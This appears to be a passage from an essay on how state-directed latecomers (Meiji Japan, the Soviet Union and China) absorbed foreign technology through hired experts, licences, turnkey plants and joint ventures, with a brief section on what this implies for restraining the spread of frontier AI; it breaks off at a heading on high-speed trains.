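# How state-directed latecomers absorbed foreign technology, and what this implies for AI nonproliferation

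## Background: three catch-up programmes and the terms needed to compare them

A latecomer is a country that industrialises, or takes up a particular technology, after others have done so. Most countries are latecomers to most technologies and acquire them through ordinary trade. In a state-directed latecomer, the government runs the acquisition as a programme. It decides which industries the country needs, looks abroad for the knowledge and machinery, pays for much of it and often owns the first factories. Japan after 1868, the Soviet Union and China after 1978 are three large examples. Economists call the country with the most advanced technology the leader and the one catching up the follower. The same terms apply to companies. Governments now argue over whether they can keep the most capable AI systems from spreading. These three programmes show how technology has spread when a determined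 state wanted it, sometimes against the wishes of the technology's owners.

### The three programmes

Japan industrialised under foreign pressure. The Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers since the early seventeenth century, had closed the country in 1639, keeping only a restricted trade with the Dutch and the Chinese. In 1853 American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry forced the country to open. The treaties that followed took away Japan's right to set its own tariffs and to try foreigners under Japanese law. A new government took power in 1868 in the name of the Emperor Meiji. Its leaders gradually concluded that independence required military strength, which in turn required industry, according to *総論* ("General Remarks"), a background paper for a Japanese research project on technology transfer.

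The first directing body was the Ministry of Public Works (also translated as the Ministry of Engineering), which existed from 1870 to 1885. Edmund Morel, a British railway engineer, had suggested creating it, according to *Industry*, by Japan's National Diet Library, and it ran state railways, mines and machine works with many hired foreigners. It invested mainly in railways and mines. Losses accumulated, and after 1873 a new Home Ministry gradually took the lead, according to JACAR, a digital archive of Japanese official records.

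Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) report in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that Japan had no modern spinning or weaving mills in 1870. That year, 84 per cent of the technical books they found in library catalogues were in English, French, German or Italian, so an entrepreneur who read only Japanese had almost nothing to read. Fifteen years after the change of government, primary products still made up 80 per cent of exports. The share of manufactures in exports tripled between 1883 and 1896, and by 1910 Japanese textile mills produced nearly as much per unit of capital as British ones.

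The Soviet programme began with the first Five-Year Plan in 1928 and aimed to build heavy industry and the armaments it makes possible. In 1931 Stalin told factory managers that the country was fifty to a hundred years behind the advanced economies and had ten years to catch up. The state planning committee, Gosplan, turned the leadership's aims into targets for individual enterprises. Hanson explains in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* that planners disliked foreign suppliers, whom they could not command. Factory directors wanted Western machines because domestic suppliers tended to deliver late and neglect quality, and because once a machine was in the plan, the factory received the money for it. The planners responded by rationing imports that cost convertible currency.

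Official figures overstate what the programme achieved in its first decade. In 1951 the economist Alexander Gerschenkron showed that Soviet statisticians had valued new output at the prices of 1926–27, when machines were scarce and expensive. This gave the most weight to the goods whose output grew fastest. Fishlow (2003), in a review of Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, notes that the fault lay in this technique and not in false underlying statistics. In 1990, near the end of the Soviet period, output per head in Russia was about a third of the American level, according to estimates used in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages* (Lin 2016).

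China's programme dates from December 1978, when the Communist Party leadership around Deng Xiaoping put economic modernisation ahead of class struggle and began to open the country to foreign trade and investment. The slogan of the time was the "four modernisations", of agriculture, industry, defence, and science and technology. The party set the direction and the State Planning Commission (now the National Development and Reform Commission) approved large projects, with no single ministry in charge. Research schemes such as the 863 Programme of 1986 paid for work in fields where China lagged, including information technology, lasers and biotechnology. China also let foreign companies own and run factories there, which the Soviet Union refused to allow for nearly all of its programme. By Lin's figures, China's output per head was 5 per cent of the American level in 1950, 6 per cent in 1980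 and 22 per cent in 2008.

Income per head is a crude measure of technological distance. The Soviet Union and China both built nuclear weapons and launched satellites while most of their people were poor.

### The advantages of backwardness, and a condition

Gerschenkron's account is still the usual starting point for explaining why such programmes arise. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that a backward country's development may differ fundamentally from an advanced country's "by the very virtue of its backwardness". Much thinking about industrialisation in his day followed Marx in supposing that the advanced country shows the backward one its own future, which Gerschenkron called a half-truth.

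The advantage lies in a backlog of inventions. Other countries have already run the failed experiments and found out which machines work. A latecomer can start with the newest design and meets no resistance from users of the old one. It lacks things that the early industrialisers built up slowly, such as savings, skilled workers and experienced managers. Gerschenkron claimed that institutions can substitute for these, and that the substitutes become more forceful the further behind a country starts. England industrialised largely through the market, Germany relied on big banks, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state took a direct part. He expected the most backward countries to industrialise in a sudden spurt, with very large plants, a preference for machinery over consumer goods and heavy pressure on consumption. In Fishlow's summary, they also depend more on borrowed technology.

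Few poor countries caught up during the twentieth century, so being behind cannot simply be an advantage. Lin points out that more than 80 per cent of countries have persistently had half the American income per head or less. Fishlow objects that the theory explains little about which domestic classes and interests control the interventionist state, and that it gives failures no central place. A World Bank discussion of work by Granick, who studied Soviet industry, suggests that advanced techniques introduced too early may slow long-term growth, because borrowing them does not make up for missing technical and managerial skills.

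The economist Moses Abramovitz built a condition of this kind into the theory in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), which begins with why a follower should grow faster at all. Suppose a factory in the leading country replaces a twenty-year-old machine, the best available when it was installed, with the best of today. It gains twenty years of progress. A follower's machine of the same age may have been thirty years out of date when it was installed, so replacing it with the best of today gains fifty years. If best practice improves by 2 per cent a year, the leader's new machine is about 1.5 times as productive as the old one, and the follower's about 2.7 times. The gain shrinks as the follower modernises, so catching up tends to slow down.

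But backwardness is seldom an accident, and its causes may also keep a country from using the technology it borrows. Abramovitz therefore added a requirement he called social capability. It covers technical competence, for which years of schooling are a rough proxy, and institutions able to finance and manage large enterprises. The countries with the most potential to catch up are those that are "technologically backward but socially advanced". Japan before 1868 seems to fit. *The effects of the unequal treaties on normative, economic and institutional changes* (Atsumi and Bernhofen, 2011) describes an isolated country that had missed the industrial revolution but had large money-changing houses, a futures market for rice and a city of more than a million people. This is easier to see in hindsight, and Abramovitz admitted that no one knows just what social capability means or how to measure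 it. A narrower term, absorptive capacity, refers to a receiver's ability to understand, reproduce and improve the particular technology it acquires.

Abramovitz tested the catch-up hypothesis on sixteen countries between 1870 and 1979. He ranked them by their productivity at the start and by their growth afterwards. The correlation between the two rankings would be −1 if the least productive country grew fastest, the next least productive second fastest, and so on. Over the whole period it was −0.97. The pattern was much less regular over shorter spans, with correlations of −0.32 between 1870 and 1890 and +0.48 between 1938 and 1950, when war had favoured some of the countries already ahead. The sample also favours the hypothesis, since all sixteen countries were industrialised by the end of the period. It includes Japan but not the Soviet Union or China.

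*Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012) presents a later formal model centred on a similar condition. In the model, technology flows in freely from abroad, but a country has to accumulate skills at home. Depending on its policies and starting point, the economy either keeps pace with the frontier or settles at a low level of technology that further progress abroad does not raise.

### Kinds of knowledge and kinds of channel

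A latecomer needs both codified knowledge, which others have written down, and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and cannot fully learn from documents. A bread recipe gives the weight of the flour and the oven temperature, but it is much less help in judging when the dough has been kneaded enough, which bakers learn by handling it.

Textile mills needed both. *The American Cotton Spinner*, an 1851 manual that Juhász and colleagues take as an example, covered everything from the dimensions of the building to the gearing and the maintenance of each machine. For silk, the Japanese government opened a model mill at Tomioka in 1872, with French technology and French experts, and trained women from all over the country there. According to the National Diet Library, one of them, Wada Ei, spent fifteen months at Tomioka, then took the skill home to Nagano and taught it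 to the women at a new private mill.

Even codified knowledge is useful only to people who can read it. Japanese translators at first had no words for much of the new machinery, so the government had to create a large dictionary of technical terms before they could translate much.

Technology passes from one country to another through channels such as hiring experts, licensing, copying and espionage. Hanson sorts these channels by whether the technology's owner takes part. He calls channels such as buying a machine or a licence negotiable, because they need a willing seller. Reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to work out its design, does not need the owner's agreement. Neither does industrial espionage, which the owner often does not know about. Hiring counts as negotiable, although the expert is the one who consents, and a former employer may object strongly.

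When a technology's owner consents to a transfer, the recipient often gets help as well as hardware. A seller who wants to keep a customer may install the machine, train the operators and supply spare parts, whereas engineers who receive drawings from a spy must work out the rest themselves. But the owner's government can forbid a sale, and during the Cold War the United States and its allies restricted sales to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. States shift between channels with and without consent as circumstances allow. Hanson writes that under Stalin the Soviet Union relied mainly on channels without consent, apart from a burst of contracts for complete factories during the first Five-Year Plan and American deliveries during the Second World War. After Stalin died in 1953, trade with the West expanded and purchases became more substantial.

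### Frontier AI and the meaning of restraint

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions or more. In the first stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, while the training software adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. This can take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Later training uses examples of good answers, people's ratings of the model's replies, and tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming, to turn the text predictor into a useful assistant. The final numbers are called the model's weights.

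A model's weights do not fit neatly into the division between codified and tacit knowledge. They are computer files, and an exact copy works as well as the original for anyone who has the code and enough chips to run it. But nobody can read them as a mill owner could read a spinning manual, and they contain no account of how the developer produced them. Someone who steals them could therefore run the model and still be unable to build the next one.

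Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests over the internet and receive the model's answers. API customers don't receive the weights, but a rival can collect the answers and use them to train its own model, a technique known as distillation.

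Nonproliferation, a term taken from nuclear weapons policy, is policy meant to stop or delay the spread of a dangerous capability to further holders. One approach is denial, in which the leader withholds technology from a rival through export controls, secrecy or security. The leader can also restrain itself. Development restraint means building more capable systems more slowly or not at all, and release restraint means building a system but limiting who may use it or learn how it works. A company that offers its newest model only to vetted customers practises release restraint, but someone could still steal the model's weights. If the company had put off training the model, there would be no weights to steal, though a competitor might train an equivalent without its help.

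How much either kind of restraint achieves depends on which channels carry frontier AI from the leader to its followers, and on whether the followers slow down when the leader does. Abramovitz's reasoning gives some reason to think they would, because a follower draws on a backlog of technology that someone else has to keep filling. But he also allowed that a follower may overtake the leader if its own capabilities grow as it catches up.

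## Hiring foreign experts and training people abroad

A latecomer can acquire tacit knowledge by hiring foreigners who have it or by sending its own people abroad to learn alongside them. Meiji Japan did both, and its government intended from the beginning to employ the foreigners only temporarily.

### Japan's hired foreigners

The Japanese called these employees *oyatoi gaikokujin*, or hired foreigners. The central government hired more than 3,000 Westerners during the Meiji period, which ended in 1912, according to *Japanese Engineering and Scotland* (Araki, 2007). Far fewer worked there at any one time. Yearly counts from official yearbooks, given in Shirahata's *The modernization of transport and communications in Japan*, peak at 527 in 1875 and fall to 132 by 1883. The Ministry of Public Works was the largest employer. In 1872 it had 153 of the 213 foreigners counted, including 52 Britons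 on the railways and 33 on the lighthouses.

The Meiji government's foreign experts were expensive. Most earned between 100 and 700 yen a month, while Iwakura Tomomi, one of the highest officials in the government, earned 600. William Cargill, who ran the railway project, earned 2,000. *Early Meiji Japan and Public History* (Austin and Best, 2022) cites an estimate that in 1879 the salaries of 130 foreigners took three-fifths of the spending of what it calls the Ministry of Mines. The number of foreigners suggests that this was the Ministry of Public Works, which had 134 that year by Shirahata's figures.

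The government had good reason to want to stop paying these salaries. Contracts usually ran for two to five years, and employers expected the foreigner to train young Japanese. Some early recruits turned out badly, and the government found it hard to dismiss them without trouble from the treaty powers, so in 1870 the Foreign Ministry issued instructions on how to investigate candidates and word the terms of employment and dismissal. Japanese officials kept authority. William Griffis, an American teacher among those hired, wrote that the foreigners received "liberal wages" but "not a shred of power". Contracts could not guarantee good teaching, and the lighthouse service dismissed James Macintosh, a young Scottish keeper, two years into his term for violence towards his trainees.

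### Replacing the foreigners on the railways

When construction of Japan's first railway line began in 1870, the chief engineer, Edmund Morel, asked Japanese officials which gauge (the distance between the rails) he should use, and they had to ask him what a gauge was. Harada (1979), in *Japan's discovery, import, and technical mastery of railways*, tells this story to show how completely the Japanese depended on the British at first, even for pencils. Morel warned that the railways would never become self-supporting if this dependence continued, and he urged the government to train its own engineers.

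In 1876 Japan's railways employed 104 foreigners, and the jobs open to them included painting and blacksmithing as well as engineering. Japanese firemen learned to drive by watching and helping British drivers on the engines. The first Japanese driver took a train between Tokyo and Yokohama in April 1879. In 1878 Japanese engineers and labourers began an 18-kilometre line from Kyoto to Otsu, leaving only the planning of some bridges to the British. They finished its 665-metre tunnel in June 1880, ten years after Morel's arrival.

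The Japanese took over civil engineering first because they already had much of the skill. Japanese masons had built castle walls for centuries, and miners and irrigation workers knew how to dig tunnels. Some foreign practices were also wasteful in Japan. Inoue Masaru, who headed the railway bureau, recalled British masons smoothing every face of each stone when only the upper and lower faces needed it. Morel himself advised the government to use Japanese timber sleepers instead of imported iron ones.

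### The Imperial College of Engineering

Drivers and masons could learn on the job, but Japan also needed people who could plan new railway lines. To train them, the Ministry of Public Works opened a college in Tokyo in 1873, later named the Imperial College of Engineering. Its principal was Henry Dyer, a 24-year-old who had served an apprenticeship in a Glasgow foundry before taking his degrees. He drafted the curriculum on the voyage to Japan, and by his account the government accepted it without change.

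The course lasted six years and was taught in English. Students spent the first two years on general science and split the next two between the college and practical work. They spent the last two entirely on practical work, assisting on the ministry's projects. British engineers at the time learned mainly by apprenticeship, while the French and Germans put theory first. Dyer's course combined the two approaches. In return for free tuition and keep, students owed the ministry seven years' service.

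Finding students was hard because few young Japanese knew both English and mathematics. The college admitted 56 in the first year, and 23 of them graduated in 1879. The ministry paid the best graduates 30 yen a month, while a foreign professor of engineering at Tokyo University cost 350.

By 1886 the college had admitted 493 students and 211 had graduated, according to *Seeking employment during Japan's early industrialisation* (Wada, 2024). By then the problem was finding work for them. In 1882 the ministry released its students from the seven years' service because it could no longer promise them posts. Iwasaki Hikomatsu, who graduated in mechanical engineering the next year, struggled to find a job until a personal contact got him into the navy. Private companies could rarely afford an engineer. A minister who visited a plant at Onoda in 1883 found that it had no engineer and that its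 owner hesitated even to invite a government engineer to inspect it, for fear of the cost. Critics had predicted this shortage of work before the college opened. Yamao Yozo, the vice-minister who championed the college, had replied that "if you create people, they will find industry". He was right in the end, though some graduates were still looking for work in the early 1890s.

### The Iwakura Mission and the students abroad

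Yamao had trained abroad himself. In 1863, when leaving Japan was still a crime, he and four companions from the Choshu domain sailed secretly to Britain with help from the trading firm Jardine Matheson. One of the four was Ito Hirobumi, who later became prime minister. Yamao later worked as an apprentice in a Glasgow shipyard and took evening classes at Anderson College, where Dyer was also a student.

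Ito returned to Britain in 1872 with the Iwakura Mission, which took much of the government's leadership abroad for almost two years. Araki counts 46 officials and some fifty to sixty students, who sailed in December 1871 to tour the United States and Europe. They had hoped to renegotiate the unequal treaties. When Washington made clear that this was premature, they concentrated on studying how the industrial countries worked. The party split into groups to inspect factories, schools, laws and armies, and Iwakura's secretary published the observations in five volumes. A tour of this kind yields mostly codified knowledge, because practical skills such as shipbuilding can't be learned by visiting a shipyard. But it helped the leaders decide what to learn and whom to ask. In London Ito approached Hugh Matheson, who had looked after him in 1863, and Matheson's contacts led to the Glasgow professor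 who recommended Dyer.

The first students sent abroad learned less engineering than their sponsors hoped, because they arrived knowing little English and even less science. The government gradually began sending people who had finished a basic education at home. In 1880 eleven of the college's first graduates went to Britain for three years, on a living allowance equivalent to 120 yen a month, about a third of what a foreign professor earned. Several combined a year of lectures at Glasgow with jobs at an ironworks, a shipyard or railway construction sites. Watanabe Kaichi, a later graduate who paid his own way, helped to build the Forth Bridge. Of the nine college graduates known to have studied at Glasgow University, four came back to teach at the college or the university that absorbed it, which made the foreign professors unnecessary.

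### American engineers and German captives in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tended to hire whole firms. Albert Kahn, the Detroit architect of Henry Ford's largest plants, agreed in 1929 to design a tractor factory at Stalingrad. The next year his firm became consulting architect to the Soviet government and sent about 25 people to Moscow to run a design office alongside Soviet engineers and draughtsmen. The office is usually credited with designing more than 500 plants and training about 4,000 Soviet staff before the contract lapsed in 1932, after disputes over payment in foreign currency. Kahn worked from standard drawings and repeated the same structural units from one factory to the next, so Soviet designers could learn his system and keep using it after the Americans left.

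Running a plant was harder to teach. In 1930 the Arthur G. McKee company of Cleveland contracted to design a steelworks at Magnitogorsk, in the southern Urals, modelled on the one at Gary, Indiana. The two sides quarrelled over late drawings and poor construction, and the Soviet authorities took much of the plant away from McKee. They lit the first blast furnace at the start of 1932, against American advice to wait, and soon had to stop it for repairs. John Scott, an American welder who worked there, described in *Behind the Urals* (1942) how workers who had recently been peasants learned industrial trades on the site and in night schools, with many accidents. The Americans could shorten this period of learning, but the workforce still had to go through it.

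After the Second World War the Soviet Union took experts by force. On 22 October 1946 Soviet troops put more than two thousand German specialists, with their families, on trains to the Soviet Union. The rocket engineers among them worked under Helmut Gröttrup, who had worked on guidance for the V-2 missile, and most ended up on an island in Lake Seliger, north-west of Moscow. Soviet engineers led by Sergei Korolev had already spent more than a year in occupied Germany, learning about the V-2 from many of the same people.

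The Germans mattered most at the beginning. When the Soviet Union launched its first V-2s in the autumn of 1947, they helped to prepare the missiles and fix a guidance fault. After that the authorities had them design new missiles on paper, kept them away from Korolev's projects and built none of their designs. This isolation made them less useful over time, because they could not see what the Soviet engineers were learning from test flights. Nearly all the rocket specialists had gone home by the end of 1953. The R-7, the missile that launched Sputnik in 1957, came from Korolev's bureau. Historians still disagree about how far German studies influenced later Soviet designs, but the programme could continue without the Germans.

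Experts take their knowledge with them when they leave. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, helped develop a centrifuge for enriching uranium while in Soviet captivity. After his release in 1956, he went to the University of Virginia and rebuilt the machine from memory.

### Returnees to China

China has relied heavily on citizens and emigrants returning from abroad, who need not be replaced if they stay. The most famous, Qian Xuesen, returned in 1955, before the reforms of 1978. He had gone to the United States in 1935, become a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the American government withdrew his security clearance over alleged communist ties, and for the next five years it stopped him from leaving the country. In 1956 China put him in charge of its new missile research academy, where he began by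 giving introductory lectures to recruits, most of whom had never seen a missile.

The programme depended on Soviet help as well as on Qian, who is sometimes credited with all of it. The Soviet Union supplied sample missiles, drawings and advisers until it withdrew its specialists in the summer of 1960. That November China launched its own copy of a Soviet missile. Three years with the advisers had been enough for China to produce a copy, because it had a core of people able to learn from them.

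In 1978 Deng Xiaoping called for China to send students abroad by the thousands instead of a few at a time, and about fifty scholars left for the United States that December. By 2019, according to China's education ministry, 6.56 million people had gone abroad to study and 4.23 million had returned. For a long time, many of the most talented stayed abroad. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, the United States allowed tens of thousands of Chinese students to settle permanently.

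The Communist Party's personnel department launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to win such people back. The plan offered senior researchers and entrepreneurs a million yuan plus research money and housing, and allowed many of them to keep their foreign jobs and spend only part of the year in China. The original goal was about 2,000 recruits, but a United States Senate investigation reported in 2019 that the plan had brought in more than 7,000 by 2017. By the time of that report, American prosecutors had begun to pursue scientists who hid their participation from employers or funding agencies.

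Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) assessed the quality of recruits to the plan's branch for younger scientists, who had to return full-time. The recruits were good, but as a group they were less productive than the top researchers of their generation abroad. After returning, they published more than comparable scientists who had stayed overseas, mainly as senior authors. Shi and colleagues traced the gain to larger teams and more funding. The plan therefore seems to have turned good researchers into heads of laboratories. Papers are a poor measure of how much know-how the recruits passed on, but laboratory heads train students, and this is how a handful of foreigners at Dyer's college had produced hundreds of engineers.

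### Where dependence lasted

Japan appears to have replaced its foreigners more slowly outside the government. Shirahata also gives figures for private employers, which allow a comparison of foreign technicians in the two sectors.

| Year | Government | Private employers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1875 | 205 | 75 | 280 |
| 1883 | 29 | 215 | 244 |
| 1890 | 35 | 229 | 264 |
| 1897 | 7 | 281 | 288 |

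Japan had as many foreign technicians in 1897 as in 1875, but by 1897 it also had much more industry and far more Japanese who could run it, so the similar totals do not mean that the policy had failed. Wada cites counts of 86 Japanese engineers in 1880 and nearly 500 in 1890. As Japanese took over the older technologies, private companies were presumably hiring foreigners for newer ones, though the figures do not show which industries employed the foreigners.

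Locomotives are a clearer case of dependence. The railway workshops repaired imported engines from early on, but they built their first only in 1893, under British supervision and mainly from imported materials. Fully domestic production began in 1912, forty years after the first line opened and more than thirty after Japanese crews had learned to drive the trains. Harada attributes the delay to the lack of an industrial base. A British engineer could teach a Japanese mechanic to assemble a locomotive, but Japan did not yet have the industries to supply the steel, castings and machine tools.

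## Licences, turnkey factories and joint ventures

A hired engineer can sell only his own knowledge. Drawings, patents and machine specifications usually belong to companies, so a latecomer has to deal with those companies to get them lawfully. The three main ways to do so are licences, turnkey factories and joint ventures.

A licence is permission to make a product or use a process that someone else owns, usually for a fee or a royalty on each unit. A buyer may learn nothing from a patent licence alone, because patents are public documents, so buyers often also ask for know-how, such as working drawings, material specifications and some training. In a turnkey contract, the supplier designs a complete plant, installs the equipment and gets it running before handing it over. The supplier has to teach people to operate the plant, but not to design the next one. A joint venture is a company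 that a foreign firm and a local firm own together. The foreign partner has to keep teaching for as long as it wants the factory to earn money, though it can do the design work in its own country.

Actual contracts mix these forms. Shpotov's *Russia and the Americanisation process (1900-1930s)* reports that Soviet technical assistance agreements of the late 1920s required the foreign firm to design the factory, specify every machine, hand over its patents, know-how and later improvements, send its best engineers, and let Soviet staff study in its workshops. The Soviet side covered the costs, paid a fee and supplied labour and materials. Western companies preferred this to investing capital in the Soviet Union.

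### Ford and the Gorky plant

The Soviet Union built fewer than 2,000 motor vehicles in 1929. That May, Valery Mezhlauk, a senior economic official, signed an agreement with the Ford Motor Company. Ford would provide nine years of technical help to build and run a plant at Nizhny Novgorod (renamed Gorky in 1932). The plant would make Ford's current car, the Model A, and the related AA truck. Time's *Business* reported a planned capacity of 100,000 cars a year and Soviet purchases of $30 million of Ford products within four years. Most of this money was for 72,000 unassembled cars and trucks.

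Ford charged no royalties on its patents, much as some AI developers now give away model weights. It also let foreign delegations study its River Rouge works and return to update their knowledge, according to *Roundtable XXIII-28* (Lichtenstein, Ironside and colleagues, 2022), a set of reviews of Stefan Link's history *Forging Global Fordism*. Ford expected to earn its income from selling kits of parts. The kits also suited the learners, because workers could start with final assembly and later move on to making engines and castings.

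A second American firm, the Austin Company of Cleveland, designed the buildings. Within a year Soviet planners raised the production target to 140,000 vehicles, according to *Building the "Soviet Detroit"* (1990). Shpotov describes constant friction on the site. Austin worked quickly from standard steel frames and trusses, a method Soviet engineers thought wasteful. They calculated each structure separately to save materials, and many tried to alter the drawings. Most of the labourers were seasonal workers from the villages, who moved earth with hand tools. Harry Miter, an Austin vice-president, told Soviet officials that their work was improving, although the concrete did not reach American standards.

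About 200 Soviet workers went to the United States for training, according to People's World, and Ford sent engineers and foremen to train workers at the plant. Other foreigners came on their own initiative, including Walter and Victor Reuther, skilled workers from Detroit who later helped to lead the American car workers' union. They spent about a year and a half at Gorky from 1933, as Victor recalled in *Victor Reuther on the Soviet Experience, 1933-35*.

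Feodor Chinchenko, a veteran of the plant, complained in an interview for PBS's *Yanks for Stalin* that its machines were obsolete by 1933, and claimed that Ford had sent old equipment to prevent competition. A simpler explanation is that Ford replaced the Model A in America in 1932 and no longer needed the tools for it. Chinchenko admitted that the machines were good enough to learn on.

The plant opened in January 1932 and ran badly. Shpotov found complaints in the archives about missing blueprints, untranslated Ford specifications and poor parts from other Soviet factories. A smaller assembly plant in Moscow, an exact technical copy of a Ford one, used only 56 per cent of its capacity in 1931, mainly because supplies did not arrive. In Detroit, Ford's methods depended on hundreds of reliable suppliers, which it could not transfer. Even so, Soviet output of motor vehicles, mostly trucks,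 rose from about 24,000 in 1932 to about 200,000 in 1937, and Gorky was the largest producer.

The Soviet side ended the agreement early, on 22 November 1934, according to Unique Cars and Parts' *The History of GAZ*. Short of foreign currency, it had bought fewer vehicles than it had promised, and Ford lost money on the venture, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company's Foundry at Molotov Avtozavod, Gorky, USSR, 1935*. In 1936 the plant, now operating without Ford, introduced a car adapted from a newer Ford design, and it kept building trucks derived from the Model A until after the Second World War.

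The government then added to the plant's problems. The Stakhanovite campaign of the mid-1930s rewarded individuals for breaking production records, which makes little sense on an assembly line, where one worker's extra output only piles up in front of the next. During the purges, the police arrested managers with foreign connections. Stepan Dybets, who had led the first delegation to River Rouge, was among those who died. Yet flow production returned to prominence at Gorky before and during the war, according to Soderstrom's *Review of Forging Global Fordism*.

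### The Nene engines

Britain tried in 1946 to sell a product without selling the ability to make it. Soviet representatives had asked to buy two models of Rolls-Royce jet engine, the Nene and the smaller Derwent, along with the right to manufacture them. The Labour government classed the manufacturing rights as secret and refused to sell them. It also withheld an export licence for the engines for some months, but granted it in the autumn under Soviet pressure. Rolls-Royce had delivered 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents by January 1948. The government banned further exports two months later.

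Toby Low, a minister in the Conservative government that followed, told Parliament in 1953 that Britain had been about five years ahead in jet engines in 1946, but that its lead in this type had shrunk to three years or less by 1949 (Hansard, 1953). He put the effect of the sale at about two years. By October 1949, he said, Soviet fighter squadrons had the MiG-15, and Soviet factories were mass-producing an almost exact copy of the Nene to power it. In 1951, after captured parts had been examined, another minister said that some of the copies had been developed to give more thrust (Hansard, 1951).

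The Labour MP George Wigg, who had opened the debate, argued that the real secret was the know-how, which the Russians "could not get" even with the engine in their hands. This was a reasonable view of tacit knowledge, but it underestimated the Soviet Union, which had already put two German jet engines into production and had specialists who could measure the Nene's parts, analyse its alloys and work out how to make them. Wigg's better argument was that the Soviet Union might have developed something as good from the German engines. Low answered that it had chosen the Nene because the Nene was better. Low's figure of two years remains an estimate by a politician with an interest in blaming his opponents. The captured Soviet engines prove that the Soviet Union copied the Nene, but they cannot show how long it would have needed without the sale.

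The American company Pratt & Whitney obtained a licence for the Nene, with full drawings, and built it as the J42 for the Navy's Panther fighter. American squadrons began to receive Panthers in 1949. By Low's account, the MiG-15, whose engine Soviet engineers had derived from the Nene without a licence, reached Soviet squadrons the same year. Withholding the licence seems to have caused little delay for engineers this capable.

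### Spinning machinery for Japan

Japan's cotton industry bought its technology mostly without the state. Around 1880 the government had imported British machinery for a string of small mills with about 2,000 spindles each, many of them driven by water wheels, but most of them struggled. The financier Shibusawa Eiichi concluded that the mills were too small and raised private capital for the Osaka Spinning Company, which opened in 1883 with 10,500 spindles and a steam engine. To get an engineer, he persuaded Yamanobe Takeo, a Japanese student in London, to take up spinning, and Yamanobe paid a mill owner in Blackburn to let him learn on the shop floor.

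The machines came from Platt Brothers of Oldham, the largest textile machinery maker in the world. The mills needed no licence because they wanted to spin yarn, not build spinning machines. Platt had good reason to help its customers succeed. Its fitters assembled the equipment, and it advised on which machinery suited each kind of cotton. The Osaka company made good profits, imitators followed, and their trade association circulated technical and commercial information among the mills. Spinning mules needed skilled spinners, but young women could quickly learn to run ring frames. Japanese mills switched rapidly from mules to ring frames from the late 1880s, while many Lancashire mills kept their mules for decades.

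The Japanese mills later took Asian markets from Lancashire. Platt had sold machinery to Lancashire's rivals but not to its own, and for a long time it gained from this. Japan learned to make textile machinery much later than it learned to use it. In 1929 Platt agreed to pay £100,000 for rights to an automatic loom that Toyoda Sakichi and his son had developed in Japan.

### Market access for technology: the Chinese car industry

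Unlike Meiji Japan and the Soviet Union, China could offer foreign companies access to a huge consumer market. In exchange, it asked for technology. Economists call this arrangement "quid pro quo".

China made only 2,600 passenger vehicles in 1978. The idea of a joint venture came up that year in talks with a visiting General Motors delegation, according to *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024). American Motors formed the first one in Beijing in 1983, and Volkswagen followed in Shanghai in 1984. Both avoided a tariff of about 250 per cent by shipping kits for assembly in China, but their Chinese partners learned little from this. In 1994 the Chinese government therefore banned kit assembly, required research centres and local parts, and capped foreign ownership at 50 per cent. The Chinese partner was always a state company.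 World Trade Organization rules, which China accepted in 2001, forbid governments to openly demand technology in return for market access, so China relied mainly on the ownership cap to obtain it until lifting the cap in 2022.

Chinese cars improved greatly under these rules. Bai and colleagues compared three groups of models using surveys by the market research company J.D. Power, which asked new owners about faults in their first months of driving.

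| Maker | Faults per 100 vehicles, 2001–03 | Faults per 100 vehicles, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Chinese firms with a joint venture | 485 | 123 |
| Chinese firms without one | 348 | 133 |

The firms with foreign partners started behind the other Chinese firms and finished slightly ahead. The partnerships may not have caused this gain, because all the firms with partners were state-owned and might have developed differently from the others even without partners. They had also launched too few cars of their own before the partnerships to allow a before-and-after comparison.

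Bai and colleagues looked instead at what each car was good at. BMW's joint venture with Brilliance made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's with First Auto Works made fuel-efficient cars. If know-how had passed to the partners, Brilliance's own models should be better on engines than on other features, and First Auto Works' own models better on fuel economy. For each feature of each model, the researchers removed the parts of the score that reflected the model's overall quality that year and how cars of its class did on that feature, leaving the model's relative strength. They then paired every Chinese model with every joint-venture model and tested whether strengths matched more closely when the makers were partners.

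Chinese carmakers' own models resembled their joint ventures' models slightly more than other Chinese firms' models did. When a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher on a feature, the Chinese partner's own models in the same class scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese firms' models did. This resemblance was 17 per cent as strong as that between two models from the same joint venture. From this, Bai and colleagues estimate that the partnerships contributed 8.3 per cent of the improvement in the partners' cars between 2001 and 2014, relative to firms without a foreign partner.

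The pattern also holds for joint ventures from the 1980s and 1990s, when Chinese firms had too little experience of passenger cars to choose a partner for its particular strengths. It appears between factories in different provinces, and it grew stronger as the joint venture built more cars. Very few patents changed hands. Know-how seems to have spread through workers and suppliers, since the pattern was stronger where more workers had changed employers, according to LinkedIn histories, and where the two firms shared more suppliers.

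The estimate of 8.3 per cent leaves out any gains that all Chinese car makers shared from the foreign presence, such as better suppliers and a pool of trained workers. Those gains may have been much larger, which suggests that China could have had most of the benefit by letting foreign firms build cars there on their own terms. Without the ownership rules, however, those firms might have brought different models or bought fewer parts locally.

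### High-speed trains

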